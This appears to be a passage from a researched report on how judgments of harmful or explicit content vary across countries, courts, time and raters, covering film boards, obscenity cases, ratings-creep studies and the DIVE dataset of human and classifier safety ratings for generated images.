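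Agreement about extreme gore doesn't extend to explicit sex. *Blue Is the Warmest Colour*, a French drama with long sex scenes between two women, was the most heavily restricted of the 102 films that all six jurisdictions in New Zealand's comparison had rated, yet a 12-year-old could see it in France.

In Gledoskop's list, France restricted only *The Purge: Anarchy*, *Deliver Us from Evil* and the second *Sin City*. It rated them 12, while each of the other six countries gave them at least a 15. Even so, the same films were rated highest in France as elsewhere. Countries agreed less on the films with lower ratings, and Sweden rated *Maleficent* less suitable for young children than *Sex Tape*. But neighbouring Denmark and Sweden, which use the same age categories, gave identical ratings to eleven of the twelve films.

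A binary label with one fixed cutoff would make the countries seem to disagree more than they do about which films are the most extreme. If every film with a minimum age of 15 or more counted as unsafe, Britain would reject seven of the twelve films, Sweden six, Germany four and France none. The sample is small and mostly American entertainment, so these proportions are weak evidence about images in general.

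### A dispute over cuts in India

Comparisons of ratings leave out films that a board refuses to pass. *Santosh*, by the British-Indian director Sandhya Suri, follows a policewoman who investigates the murder of a girl from the Dalit community, at the bottom of the caste system. India's Central Board of Film Certification objected to the film's portrayal of misogyny, Islamophobia and violence in the police, and demanded extensive cuts before cinemas could show it. Suri said in 2025 that the list of cuts ran to several pages and that the film would not work with them, so the planned cinema release was cancelled.

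Britain had chosen *Santosh* as its entry for the Academy Awards. The Indian board objected largely to what the film implied about the police, so an age rating would not have resolved the disagreement.

### How courts leave room for local values

When countries reasonably disagree about which restrictions on expression are necessary, the European Court of Human Rights gives national authorities some freedom to decide for themselves, subject to its review. It calls this freedom a margin of appreciation. The Court applied it in *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), after English courts had convicted the publisher of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a reference book for schoolchildren with a section on sex, and ordered the seized copies destroyed. The book circulated freely in Denmark, where it first appeared. The Court found no violation of freedom of expression, because Europe had no uniform conception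 of morals and national authorities know their own societies better than an international judge does.

In *Müller v. Switzerland* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights applied this to pictures. Josef Felix Müller had painted three large canvases of crude sexual acts, some involving animals, for an exhibition in Fribourg. The exhibition was free and open to all ages, and had no warning. Swiss courts fined Müller and the organisers and confiscated the paintings. The European court inspected the originals and upheld the fines and the confiscation, although Müller had shown similar work elsewhere in Switzerland. The authorities eventually returned the canvases.

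The margin of appreciation concerns who should decide, so neither judgment establishes that the material was harmful. In *Akdaş v. Turkey* (2010), the Court held that a state could not use the margin to block access to an erotic novel by Apollinaire that belonged to Europe's literary heritage.

Canada's Supreme Court tried to base the decision on harm instead of taste. *R. v. Butler* (1992) concerned a video shop in Winnipeg, and the question was when the "exploitation of sex" becomes "undue" under the criminal code. The Court asked what Canadians as a whole would tolerate other people seeing, given the risk that the material might lead someone to act antisocially, for example by mistreating women. It divided explicit material into three groups:

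| Explicit sexual material | Is it obscene? |
| --- | --- |
| With violence | Almost always |
| Without violence, but degrading or dehumanising | If the risk of harm is substantial |
| Neither violent nor degrading | Generally not, unless it involved children in its production |

The ban exempts material necessary to a serious artistic purpose. The test rests on a reason that people with different tastes could in principle discuss, and it would allow much that a rule against explicitness would ban. But the Court accepted that the causal link to harm was disputed and required only a reasonable basis for believing in it. Judges' own values can also affect what they consider "degrading". In *Little Sisters* (2000), the same court found that customs officers had wrongly singled out a gay and lesbian bookshop's imports.

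India's Supreme Court had adopted England's Hicklin test but abandoned it in a case about a photograph. The German magazine *Stern* had published a picture of the tennis player Boris Becker posing nude with his fiancée, Barbara Feltus, which her father had taken. Two Indian publications reprinted it, and a lawyer filed a complaint in 1993.

In *Aveek Sarkar v. State of West Bengal* (2014), India's Supreme Court ended the prosecution. It held that judges should apply contemporary community standards and consider the picture's message and setting. The accompanying article presented the couple, one white and one Black, as a statement against racism. The Court added that a nude picture is obscene only if it tends to arouse lust. The test now resembled America's, but it used Indian community standards.

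### One website, many communities

American juries apply the standards of their own communities under the Miller test. This is manageable for a cinema, but a website reaches every community at once. If community j tolerates offensiveness up to τ_j, and h(x) is how offensive a picture is, then a publisher who can't control where people view it is safe only when

$$h(x) \le \min_j \tau_j$$

so the strictest community sets the limit for the whole country. A federal appeals court blocked the Child Online Protection Act for this reason. The Act made commercial websites keep material harmful to minors away from them, and it defined that material partly by community standards.

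In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the Child Online Protection Act's reliance on community standards did not alone invalidate it, but the majority disagreed about why. Justice Thomas wrote that a publisher who wants to be judged only by tolerant communities can use a medium that reaches only those communities. Justices O'Connor and Breyer preferred a national standard for the internet. Justice Kennedy and two others took the variation between communities seriously, but wanted the lower court to work out first how much speech the Act covered. Justice Stevens dissented because he thought community standards, which were once used to protect speakers from the strictest audience, would let that audience's standards restrict speech on the internet.

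Lower courts then read these opinions in opposite ways. *United States v. Kilbride* (2009) concerned two men who had sent pornographic spam. The federal appeals court for the western states combined the separate opinions and concluded that juries should apply a national standard to the internet. It still upheld the men's convictions because the law had been unclear at the time of the trial.

The next year, in *United States v. Little*, the appeals court that covers Florida declined to follow *Kilbride* and kept the local standard. Paul Little made pornography in California, where *Kilbride* applied, but prosecutors brought the case in Tampa. A national standard would stop prosecutors from choosing a strict town for the trial. But jurors have little idea what the whole country accepts, which is one reason *Miller* had not required a national standard.

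The choice between the two standards matters less if American communities mostly agree, and the one serious attempt to prove that they don't failed. Barbara Nitke, a New York photographer whose subjects included sadomasochistic couples, challenged the federal ban on online obscenity. In *Nitke v. Gonzales* (2005), a three-judge court accepted that she had a real reason to fear prosecution. But it found that the plaintiffs had not shown how much protected speech the ban put at risk, or that standards varied enough from place to place to make that amount substantial. The Supreme Court affirmed without an opinion.

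*Nitke* is a useful check on the film studies, because a gap between Sweden and Singapore doesn't imply a similar one between New York and Tampa. It is weaker as evidence that Americans agree, because the plaintiffs had the burden of proof and the evidence they needed is hard to find. Few pictures ever come before a jury, and almost none come before juries in several towns. Film boards provide such repeated verdicts, but the United States has only one board for the whole country.

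## How judgments of the same content have changed over time

Film boards also give repeated verdicts over time, because distributors reissue old films and submit them for a new rating. Drift has two forms that researchers can measure. One is a new verdict on the same work. The other is a change in what a rating category contains, for example if PG-13 films become more violent from one decade to the next. If r(x, t) is the rating of work x in year t, and v is a score for some kind of content, such as violence, the two quantities are

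$$r(x, t_2) - r(x, t_1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[v \mid r = k,\, t_2] - \mathbb{E}[v \mid r = k,\, t_1]$$

where k is a rating category. The first compares a work with itself, but it exists only for works that somebody submits twice. The second can cover hundreds of films, but they are different films in each period, so it can change while the board's standard stays the same. Suppose a board gives a PG-13 to every film with a violence score from 3 to 6. If film-makers stop making films that score 3 or 4 and start making films that score 5 or 6, the average for the category rises from 3.5 to 5.5, even though the board would have rated every one of those films the same way in both periods.

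### Works that received a second verdict

In 1999 Japan's Supreme Court upheld a customs ban on a catalogue of photographs by the American artist Robert Mapplethorpe, whose work includes close-ups of male genitals. In 2008 the same court ruled that another book of his photographs, which contained some of the same pictures, was not obscene. The court treated the cases differently because customs had judged the catalogue several years earlier and because the two books were composed differently. In the second book, the disputed photographs were a small part of a long survey of the artist's career. Since the date and the surrounding work both changed, we can't tell from the rulings how much either one mattered.

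A British reversal has a clearer explanation. *Visions of Ecstasy* is a 19-minute film in which a figure representing the Spanish mystic St Teresa of Avila interacts sexually with the crucified Christ. The BBFC refused to pass it for video in 1989. The board has to avoid passing anything that might break the criminal law, and it thought that releasing the film might be blasphemous libel. Removing the offending material would have cut the film by half, according to the Associated Press (2012). The European Court of Human Rights upheld the refusal in 1996, but the ban was lifted in 2012, according to the National Secular Society's *Ban lifted on Visions of Ecstasy after 23 years* (2012).

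Britain abolished the offence of blasphemy in 2008, and in 2012 the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) gave the film *Visions of Ecstasy* an 18 without cuts. According to the BBFC's account of the case, *Visions Of Ecstasy*, the board still expected the film to offend some viewers but no longer had grounds to refuse it. The verdict changed because the law did, so it isn't evidence that people had come to find the images milder.

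The BBFC's *The Last Temptation of Christ* records that the board passed Martin Scorsese's film of that name uncut at 18 in 1988, and that the Director of Public Prosecutions agreed that a jury was unlikely to find it blasphemous. A handful of local authorities banned it anyway. By 2000 the controversy had receded, and the board lowered the rating to 15 for the DVD, though the blasphemy law was still in force.

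*Mary Poppins* is the most informative of these cases because the board described the film in almost the same words both times. In the film, an elderly man who believes he is commanding a ship twice uses "Hottentots", an old and derogatory European name for the Khoikhoi people of southern Africa. The BBFC's *Mary Poppins* notes in its entry for the 2013 cinema release that the man uses the word but doesn't direct it at any other character. The board concluded that the film contained no material likely to offend or harm. The entry for February 2024 has the same description of the word but includes a warning about discriminatory language.

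*Mary Poppins* had long been rated U, the mildest British rating, but was raised to PG in 2024. The BBFC's *Meeting of the Statutory Classifiers* (2024) explains that discriminatory language is unlikely to be acceptable at U unless the work clearly disapproves of it, and *Mary Poppins* doesn't. In the film, a man shouts a discriminatory word at chimney sweeps whose faces are black with soot, then fires fireworks at them. The board made its decision more than two months before its current guidelines came into force, so those guidelines can't be the cause. The board may have changed the wording of its rule since 2013 or only the way it applied the rule, but its description of the scene was still accurate in 2024. An operator who had stored that description, and not just "safe for all ages", could have applied the new standard without watching the film again.

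Individual reversals can't show how often ratings change, because the reversals that become known aren't a representative sample. When a distributor resubmits an old film, the BBFC judges it by current guidelines and may raise, lower or keep its rating. Distributors resubmit films they expect to sell, and newspapers rarely report that an old film has kept its rating.

### What American ratings contained

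Researchers who want a larger sample have measured the second kind of drift, in which stronger content appears under the same rating over time. They call it ratings creep and have measured it mostly in the United States.

In 2004, Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota of the Harvard School of Public Health published the study that made the term "ratings creep" well known. They matched the ratings of 1,906 films released from 1992 to 2003 with content scores from Kids in Mind and Screen It, the two companies whose scores Price and colleagues later used to compare countries. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Study finds ‘ratings creep’* (2004), violence rose in PG and PG-13 films, sexual content in PG, PG-13 and R films, and profanity in PG-13 and R films. Thompson and Yokota concluded that the MPAA had become more lenient, and that some recent PG-13 films might have received an R in 1992.

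Their method depends on the two companies having kept their own standards steady. If the companies' reviewers had become stricter or more thorough over those years, the scores would have risen even for identical films. The results also depend on what the scores count. In one of the study's examples, *The Santa Clause* (1994, rated PG) contained less violence than its 2002 sequel, which was rated G. The National Catholic Register's *'Ratings Creep'* objected that the original has risqué jokes and deals with a divorce, which could upset many children more than anything in the sequel. A parent who cares most about such themes would think the MPAA rated the two films correctly.

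Nalkur, Jamieson and Romer (2010), in *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System*, used their own coding to score how explicit the violence and sex were in 855 films. The sample was half of the 30 top-grossing films of each year from 1950 to 2006. They defined violence as one character intentionally hurting another or showing an intention to, and sexual content as sexual activity or behaviour that suggested it was about to happen.

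*Under MPAA's Rating System, PG-13 Movies Contain Increasingly Violent Content* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2010) found ratings creep for violence but not for sex. PG-13 films from 2001 to 2006 were significantly more violent than R films from 1977 to 1984, while explicit sex increased only in R films. The Portland Press Herald reports that sexual content in PG and R films had stabilised by the late 1970s and then declined somewhat.

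The two studies therefore agree about violence and disagree about sex. They covered different years and films, and a company's score for all the sexual material in a film, including jokes, may rise while the most explicit scene stays the same. Researchers found no significant rise in violence, sex, drinking, smoking or drug use within any rating among the 100 top-grossing films of each year from 1996 to 2004. Nine years may be too short to reveal a slow trend, but the result is a reason to doubt that ratings creep happens in every period and to every kind of content.

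### Counting gunshots

The most carefully defined measurements concern guns. *Gun Violence Trends in Movies* (Bushman, Jamieson and colleagues, 2013) extended the sample to 945 films, up to 2012. Coders divided each film into five-minute segments. For films since 1985, the first full year of the PG-13 rating, they marked every segment in which somebody fired a hand-held gun and hit a living target. They counted science-fiction beam weapons but excluded cannons and hunting.

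Five coders did this without being told a film's year or rating, although they could presumably recognise famous films and guess a decade from the clothes and cars. Their inter-rater reliability was 0.91, far above the 0.24 that Rastogi and colleagues reported for judgments of generated images. The materials differ, but the gap is consistent with people agreeing far more easily on whether a bullet hits someone than on whether a picture of it is acceptable.

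On average, 2.15 of the twelve five-minute segments in an hour of film contained gun violence in R films, compared with 1.26 in G and PG films. The R films showed no trend between 1985 and 2012, and the G and PG films declined slightly. PG-13 films had no segments with gun violence in 1985 and 1986, but rose to roughly the level of R films by 2009 and exceeded the R average in 2012.

The long trend is better evidence than the comparison for any single year. The sample contains 166 PG-13 films over 28 years, or about six a year, so two or three war films could change a year's average considerably. Any multiple used to summarize the rise also depends on the choice of baseline, because the rate started at zero. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *More gun violence seen in top-grossing PG-13 movies* (2013) describes the rise as more than a tripling, while a later article by some of the same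 researchers calls it more than a doubling.

That later article, *The Continuing Rise of Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies, 1985 to 2015* (2017), by Romer and two colleagues, found that the trend continued for another three years. One of the new films, *G.I. Joe: Retaliation*, has gun violence in 9 of its 22 segments. The article also reports that PG-13 films have more shootings than R-rated films but tend to leave out the blood and suffering, and that the shooters are more often comic-book heroes and villains. The director of the MPAA's ratings board called this "a less realistic kind of violence that's neither graphic nor brutal".

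By the board's criteria, a film with many bloodless shootings can deserve a lower rating than a film with one realistic killing. Australia's Board similarly lets detail and treatment lower the impact of a scene. A count of shootings therefore can't show that a board has relaxed a standard based on realism and gore. But bloodlessness doesn't fully explain the rise in violence in PG-13 films, because Nalkur and colleagues still found a rise when they measured how explicit the violence was.

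### Looser standards, different films or a new category

The MPAA created the PG-13 rating in 1984, after parents objected to violence in PG films such as *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*. Before then, a film slightly too violent for a PG had to get an R, and afterwards it could get a PG-13. This complicates comparisons between ratings from before and after 1984. *48 Hrs.* (1982) received an R, so a 13-year-old needed an adult to see it. A 13-year-old could see *Mission: Impossible 2* (2000) alone because it was rated PG-13, although the Annenberg researchers consider it more explicitly violent. Some of the difference between old R films and new PG-13 films could come from PG-13 taking in the mildest films that would once have been rated R.

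A new category would most naturally cause a single step, though, and gun violence in PG-13 films kept rising for about thirty years after 1984. The board may have gradually become more lenient, or studios may have gradually learned how much violence they could fit under a PG-13, which lets them sell tickets to teenagers who come without an adult. Under either explanation, we would expect more PG-13 films and fewer R films among the top-grossing films. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies Continues to Climb Past R-Rated Films* (2017) reports that PG-13 films rose from less than a third of the 30 top-grossing films in 1985–87 to more than half in 2013–15, while the share of R films fell from 40% to 23%.

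There is independent evidence that film-making changed. *New Study Finds That Violent Language in Films Has Increased* (Gardiner) describes an analysis of the dialogue of 166,534 English-language films from 1970 to 2020. A program searched for verbs such as "kill" and "murder" in sentences where a character does the killing, and left out questions and denials. Such language became more common over time, in crime films and in other genres. The sample was not limited to box-office hits or to one rating, so a ratings board could not have produced this result by moving films from R to PG-13. But the program measured only dialogue, so it could not detect violence that is shown without being mentioned.

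Smoking, by contrast, became less common in films. The share of films in which main characters smoke fell from almost 70% in 1985 to 21% in 2010, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Movie ratings growing more lax, researchers find* (2013), which attributes the decline to the habit's social stigma. Thompson and Yokota found that the MPAA had not given smoking as a reason for the rating of any film in their sample, although 79% of the films depicted it in some way. For much of that period, the amount of smoking in films was therefore changing substantially while the published reasons for ratings did not mention it.

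Jack Valenti, who still headed the MPAA in 2004, rejected the idea that a rating should mean the same thing forever. Esensten's *HSPH Finds Movies More Violent* quotes him asking whether society still had "the same acceptability bar that existed 15 years ago". If a rating is meant to predict what parents now think, it should change when their views do. Thompson answered that parents who remember what a PG-13 film contained ten years earlier will be surprised by a new one, so even a justified change in standards misleads people unless somebody tells them about it.

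The films themselves may have changed parents' tolerance. *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies* (Romer, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) tested part of this idea by showing parents a series of violent clips. Historical records leave the direction of influence unclear, because lenient ratings could have made parents more accepting, or more accepting parents could have made the board more lenient. A better test of the board itself would be to give current raters a random selection of films from the 1980s without telling them the original ratings. If they rated many of the old R films PG-13, that would show that the board's standard had become more lenient, regardless of how films had changed since, but it would not explain why.

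### Britain's rules moved in both directions

The BBFC changes its standards openly, which avoids some of these difficulties. It consults the public every four or five years, publishes its findings and then revises its guidelines. For the 2023 consultation of 12,000 people, a research company used an online survey, focus groups, film screenings and "film parties" where teenagers watched with their friends. A separate online group discussed sexual violence. The material shown to participants included 33 complete films, 28 trailers and 151 clips.

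The BBFC's *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences* compares its findings with those of the previous consultation, in 2019, and lists the resulting changes, which have applied since 1 May 2024.

| Content | Direction | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violence | Stricter | Particularly intense scenes may need a higher rating, in every category |
| Sex scenes at the 12A/15 boundary | Stricter | Detailed or long scenes that once got a 12A are more likely to get a 15 |
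| Sexual or misogynistic insults | Stricter | Words such as "bitch" may need a higher rating |
| Cannabis at 12A | More relaxed | Acceptable more often if not detailed, glamorised or frequent |
| Solvent misuse | More relaxed | The public and expert advisers thought the old rule too cautious |
| Sexual references at the 15/18 boundary | More relaxed | Especially in comedy |
| Other drugs | Unchanged | |

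ITV News' *Film censors to get tougher on violence and sex* reports that the James Bond film *Goldfinger* could go from PG to 12A, while a 2024 film about Bob Marley that would have been a 15 under the old rules is now a 12A. For the Marley film, the ratings board considered the place of cannabis in Jamaica in the 1960s and 1970s and the film's message against violence.

These two films do not by themselves show that a single scale has failed. A board could produce both changes by making the 12A category wider at each end. The difficulty appears when content moves in opposite directions across the same boundary, as sex scenes and cannabis did between 12A and 15. Suppose a classifier gives each film one severity score s, and the operator treats scores of τ or more as unsuitable for a 12A. Take a film with a sex scene that moves from 12A to 15 and a film with cannabis use that moves from 15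 to 12A. If τ′ is the new threshold, the old and new ratings together require

$$s_{\text{cannabis}} < \tau' \le s_{\text{sex}} < \tau \le s_{\text{cannabis}}$$

which is impossible, because the cannabis film's score would have to be lower than itself. Raising the threshold lets the cannabis film through but leaves the sex scene at 12A, and lowering it does the reverse. An operator with one score has to get at least one of the films wrong under the new rules.

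Separate scores for violence, sex and drugs solve this problem, because each can have its own threshold. They would not cover all of the 2024 changes. The board became more relaxed about sexual references in comedies, so a score that ignores whether a scene is a joke can't match the new rule at any threshold. The change to the rules on language concerns particular kinds of insult, so a classifier that scores all swearing by its strength would need a new definition of what to measure. In such cases somebody has to relabel the old examples before retraining the classifier.

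Suicide and self-harm rose to become the second largest concern in 2023, behind sexual violence. People told the board they wanted warnings about it, and the board said it would keep highlighting it in the content advice that accompanies each rating. Like Australia's consumer advice, this content advice gives viewers information that a binary label leaves out.

The consultation is better evidence about opinion than the American film counts, because the researchers asked people directly. It does not show why opinions changed between 2019 and 2023. Participants could have reacted to new kinds of films, to events outside the cinema or to the clips the researchers chose. The link between opinion and the rules is clearer, because the board cites the findings when it explains each rule change, though it also had expert advice on solvents.

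## Experiments on how people judge harmful images

When a film board changes a rating after twenty years, the law, the audience and the board's membership may also have changed. In an experiment, researchers can keep the material the same and change one condition at a time. For example, *Parental Desensitization to Violence and Sex in Movies* (Romer et al., 2014) varied the order in which parents watched a set of film clips.

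### The same clip, first or last

In one experiment, 1,000 American parents of children aged 6 to 17 watched six short scenes online, in random order, from films such as *Die Hard* and *Casino Royale*. After each scene, they gave the youngest age at which a child should see the film. For violence, the average answer fell from 16.9 after the first scene to 13.9 after the last. For sex, it fell from 17.2 to 14.0. Because the order was random, the later scenes were no milder on average than the earlier ones.

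A three-year shift is large for a rating system. If a platform labeled a clip unsafe whenever parents set the minimum age at 15 or higher, the average parent's rating would make the label for the same violent clip unsafe at the start of the series and safe at the end.

Healio's *Parents susceptible to violence, sex desensitization in movies* (2014) reports that the parents who watched films most often changed their answers most. Those who had watched 11 or more films went from 16.6 for the first violent clip to 12.0 for the last, while those who had watched none still gave 14.8 for the last.

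The researchers called this desensitisation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2014), where they worked, suggested that it might also affect the MPAA's raters and so contribute to ratings creep. But the experiment included no professional raters. A less worrying explanation for the result is that parents who have seen only one clip have nothing to compare it with, and may answer cautiously until they see how strong the other clips are.

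### Justified and unjustified violence

In 2018 Romer and colleagues tested whether parents were becoming emotionally numb. They showed 610 parents four 90-second scenes of gun violence. A random half saw scenes in which the shooter seemed justified, such as one from *Taken*, and the other half saw scenes of less justified violence, such as one from *Training Day*. The researchers cut out graphic blood and suffering, as PG-13 films usually do. After each clip, parents rated how upset they felt and how justified the shooter was, and suggested a suitable viewing age.

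Parents in both groups became more upset as the series went on, the opposite of what would be expected if they were becoming numb. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's account, the age they considered suitable held steady for justified violence and rose for unjustified violence, so the large drop in age didn't recur. Parents set the age almost a year lower for justified violence. For a fairly lenient parent, the estimates were 15 for justified violence and just under 16 for unjustified. How justified the violence seemed also predicted parents' answers better than how upset they felt.

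The comparison is weakened because the two groups watched different films. Two of the four unjustified clips came from R-rated films and none of the justified ones did, so realism or acting may account for some of the difference. Showing one scene with two different backstories would have isolated the effect of motive. Even so, the result fits the film boards' practice of considering a character's motive.

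How much the order of viewing matters is less clear. The researchers were surprised not to see the 2014 effect again, and noted that the parents in 2018 were less restrictive from the first clip and watched fewer clips. An organisation that employs raters can easily guard against order effects by showing each rater the images in a different random order. This stops any one image from always coming last, but it doesn't help if every rater becomes more lenient over a long shift.

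### 637 raters and 1,000 generated images

The reliability of 0.24 in *Whose View of Safety?* comes from a dataset called DIVE. To build it, Rastogi and colleagues recruited 637 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They recruited similar numbers of people for each of the 30 combinations of two genders, three generations and five ethnic categories.

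The raters judged 1,000 prompt-image pairs, each made up of a written request and the picture a generator made from it. The researchers chose 450 pairs for possible bias, 300 for sexual content and 250 for violence. Each rater judged about 50 pairs, and each pair received about 32 ratings. Raters gave each pair they saw two scores from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), one for harm to themselves and one for harm to other people. They could also answer "unsure".

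People usually thought that others would find a picture more harmful than they themselves did. Women's average score was 1.08 for themselves and 1.33 for others, and men's was 0.85 for themselves and 1.24 for others. If raters are asked only whether an image is harmful, each has to decide whether to judge the harm to themselves or to others.

To compare two groups, the researchers estimated the probability that a rating from one group would be higher than a rating from the other. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

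| Comparison | Harm to self | Harm to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters higher than White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Gen Z (18–27) higher than Gen X (44 and over) | 0.503 | 0.502 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, but with almost 32,000 ratings, even a tiny difference can be significant. The age difference is too small to matter in practice. The differences by gender and ethnicity are modest, and guessing a rater's group from one score would be little better than chance.

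Raters within the same group didn't agree much either. When the researchers divided raters by age and ethnicity, reliability ranged from 0.19 among East Asian Gen X raters to 0.33 among Black Gen Z raters. Giving each group its own label would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reached a similar result by another route. They modelled the score that rater i gives to item j as

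$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

where β₀ is the overall average, u is how strict the rater is in general, v is how harmful the item seems in general, and ε is everything else. Adding age, gender and ethnicity to the model reduced the variation in strictness between DIVE's raters by only 8.9%. Adding the cultural region of the rater's country as well brought no detectable improvement.

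Small average differences can still change the verdict on particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters, a size closer to what companies can afford. Of the 450 bias pairs, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 5 to 6%) that panels of everyone else would probably have passed.

Saakyan and colleagues report a higher figure. They sorted raters' countries into four groups by the values people there express in surveys, and found that 123 of 887 DIVE pairs (13.9%) were probably unsafe to exactly one group. But their rule was sensitive, because any score above 0 counted as "unsafe" and a group needed only three ratings. If two of the three raters objected, the estimated probability that most of the group would object was 0.69, so two people could be enough to mark a pair as culturally sensitive if the other groups clearly accepted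 it. With a stricter cutoff of 0.7, the share marked as culturally sensitive across all the datasets they studied fell from roughly 10% to about 3%.

### Why 0.24 doesn't describe ordinary images

The researchers chose DIVE's pairs because people disagreed about them. The pairs came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge in which people looked for harmless-sounding prompts that produced harmful pictures. Each pair already had six verdicts, one from the person who submitted it as unsafe and five from raters trained on a written safety standard. Rastogi and colleagues took evenly split pairs first and unanimous ones last. This changed the mix considerably:

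| How many of the six called the pair unsafe | Original collection | DIVE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33.9% | 36.6% |
| 2 to 4 | 16.5% | 52.7% |
| 5 | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| 6 | 44.2% | 5.5% |

Selection of this kind lowers reliability even if the raters stay exactly the same. For yes-or-no answers, the usual measure is roughly

$$\text{reliability} = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where D_o is the chance that two raters of the same image disagree, and D_e is the chance that two ratings of randomly chosen images disagree. Suppose raters split evenly on each of 100 images. Both chances are 0.5, so reliability is 0. Now add 50 images that everyone calls safe and 50 that everyone calls unsafe. D_o falls to 0.25, D_e stays at 0.5, and reliability rises to 0.5, although nobody has changed their mind about anything.

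A platform can't use DIVE to estimate how often its users would disagree, because ordinary traffic contains many pictures that nobody would object to. The dataset is better evidence about contested images.

### Trained raters and two classifiers

Rastogi and colleagues also compared binary labels from the five trained raters and two safety classifiers for the same 1,000 pairs. The raters labeled 24% of the pairs unsafe by majority vote, *ShieldGemma 2* labeled 25% unsafe, and LlavaGuard labeled 34% unsafe.

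Despite these similar totals, the three often disagreed about which pairs were unsafe. All three judged 88 pairs unsafe and about 51% of pairs safe, which leaves roughly 40% on which they disagreed. If they had decided independently, they would have agreed on only about 20 unsafe pairs, so they do share some idea of harm. They agreed mostly on sexual images, which made up 51 of the 88. Only 16 were bias pairs, although bias was the largest category in the dataset.

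The choice of images affects these figures too. Under the same majority rule, the trained raters had called about 53% of the original collection unsafe, so the 24% figure is partly a result of leaving out the clear cases.

The researchers then used the 637 raters' answers as the reference and counted how often each source missed a pair that those raters considered harmful. All three missed many bias pairs. The trained raters and LlavaGuard missed fewer violent and sexual pairs, while *ShieldGemma 2* did better only on sexual ones. "Missed" is a strong word because the reference used the higher of each rater's two scores, which makes the 637 raters look stricter, and because the trained raters applied a written standard while the 637 gave their own opinions. Following the standard and asking the public led to different labels, but the comparison does not establish which labels are right.

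### What the raters wrote

Raters could add a comment to any score, and they wrote 5,372 comments in total. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) examines these comments to find out why raters gave the scores they did. A third of the raters wrote no comments and 90 wrote more than 20 each, so the comments best represent the raters who commented more often.

Many scores reflected something other than the content the researchers wanted to measure. Wang and colleagues counted 168 comments that expressed confusion. Image generators sometimes distort faces, and one rater saw a technical fault where another saw a sign of pain. Raters also judged the prompt, despite instructions to concentrate on the image. One wrote that the picture wasn't harmful "but the prompt definitely is".

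One pair combined the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping" with a picture of a man covered in red. Among the reasons raters gave, "violent" appeared 28 times and "not harmful" four times. Every rater could read in the prompt that the red was paint, but nobody had told them whether the eventual viewer would see the prompt too. Some trusted the prompt, while others thought about a viewer who would see only the picture and mistake the paint for blood.

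The question about harm to others also didn't specify who the others were. The average gap between the two scores was 0.34 points for White raters and 0.14 for Black raters. The groups may have imagined different people, or the same people with different sensitivities, and the data are consistent with either explanation.

Wang and colleagues ruled out one explanation for women's higher scores, that women were reacting to pictures of women. When they removed the 350 sexual and gender-related pairs, the difference between women's and men's scores stayed nearly the same.

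### Four sources of disagreement

Raters may disagree because some weren't paying attention, the instructions were unclear, the picture lacked necessary information, or the raters have different values. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) distinguish these causes in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, after reviewing 132 publications and interviewing ten researchers. They add a fifth problem, using the wrong kind of rater, such as an AI system to answer a question about human preferences.

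The source determines the remedy:

| Source | Example | How to detect it | What helps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inattention | A rater calls an ordinary photograph of a dog harmful | Include pictures with an obvious answer, and repeat some pictures | Retraining, breaks, removing careless raters |
| Unclear instructions | Raters don't know whether viewers will see the words "red paint" | Give a random half of the raters clearer wording | Clearer wording for everyone |
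| Missing context | Nobody knows who posted a picture containing a slur | Give a random half of the raters the missing facts | Supplying the facts, or letting raters abstain |
| Different values | Raters disagree about how much an animal's suffering matters | Check whether stable disagreement remains after the other tests | Choosing a standard openly, or keeping separate labels |

Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which managers blamed low agreement on careless annotators and refused to pay large numbers of them. If the disagreement came from an ambiguous question, the managers punished annotators for a mistake the managers had made, and left the question ambiguous.

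DIVE's attention checks were five harmless image-prompt pairs, such as a photograph of an Irish dog with a matching prompt. An initial filter marked 20 raters as low quality, based on these checks and the number of ratings they completed, and the researchers reviewed other raters by hand. Such checks catch someone who clicks at random, but they can miss a careful rater who loses concentration partway through.

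Detecting lapses like that requires asking the same person about the same picture again. If k numbers the occasions, a fuller version of Saakyan and colleagues' model would be

$$H_{ijk} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_j + w_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijk}$$

Here w is the rater's lasting reaction to that particular picture, and ε is what changes from one occasion to the next. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) similarly separates systematic disagreement from random disagreement caused by fatigue or brief inattention. In DIVE, each rater judged a pair only once, so the scores can't separate w from ε.

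Researchers rarely ask a rater to judge the same item twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in an archive of language-processing research reported this kind of check. Researchers also haven't agreed on how long to wait between the two judgments. A rater who sees a picture again soon afterwards may remember their earlier answer. If the picture is repeated at the end of a long session, an order effect like the one in the 2014 experiment could be mistaken for carelessness.

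Asking raters the same question twice can't show why they consistently disagree, because someone who misunderstands an instruction will probably misunderstand it both times. To find the causes, researchers have to change the instructions or information for some raters and compare the results. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen, 2023) tested a related method on word similarity and toxic online comments. It used an initial round of judgments to measure ambiguity and disagreement separately, then added either more context or a discussion among raters, depending on each item's main problem. In the most uncertain tenth of the toxic comments, ambiguity fell by 25.7% and disagreement by 11.2%, so most of the uncertainty remained. The experiment used text, so these percentages may not apply to images.

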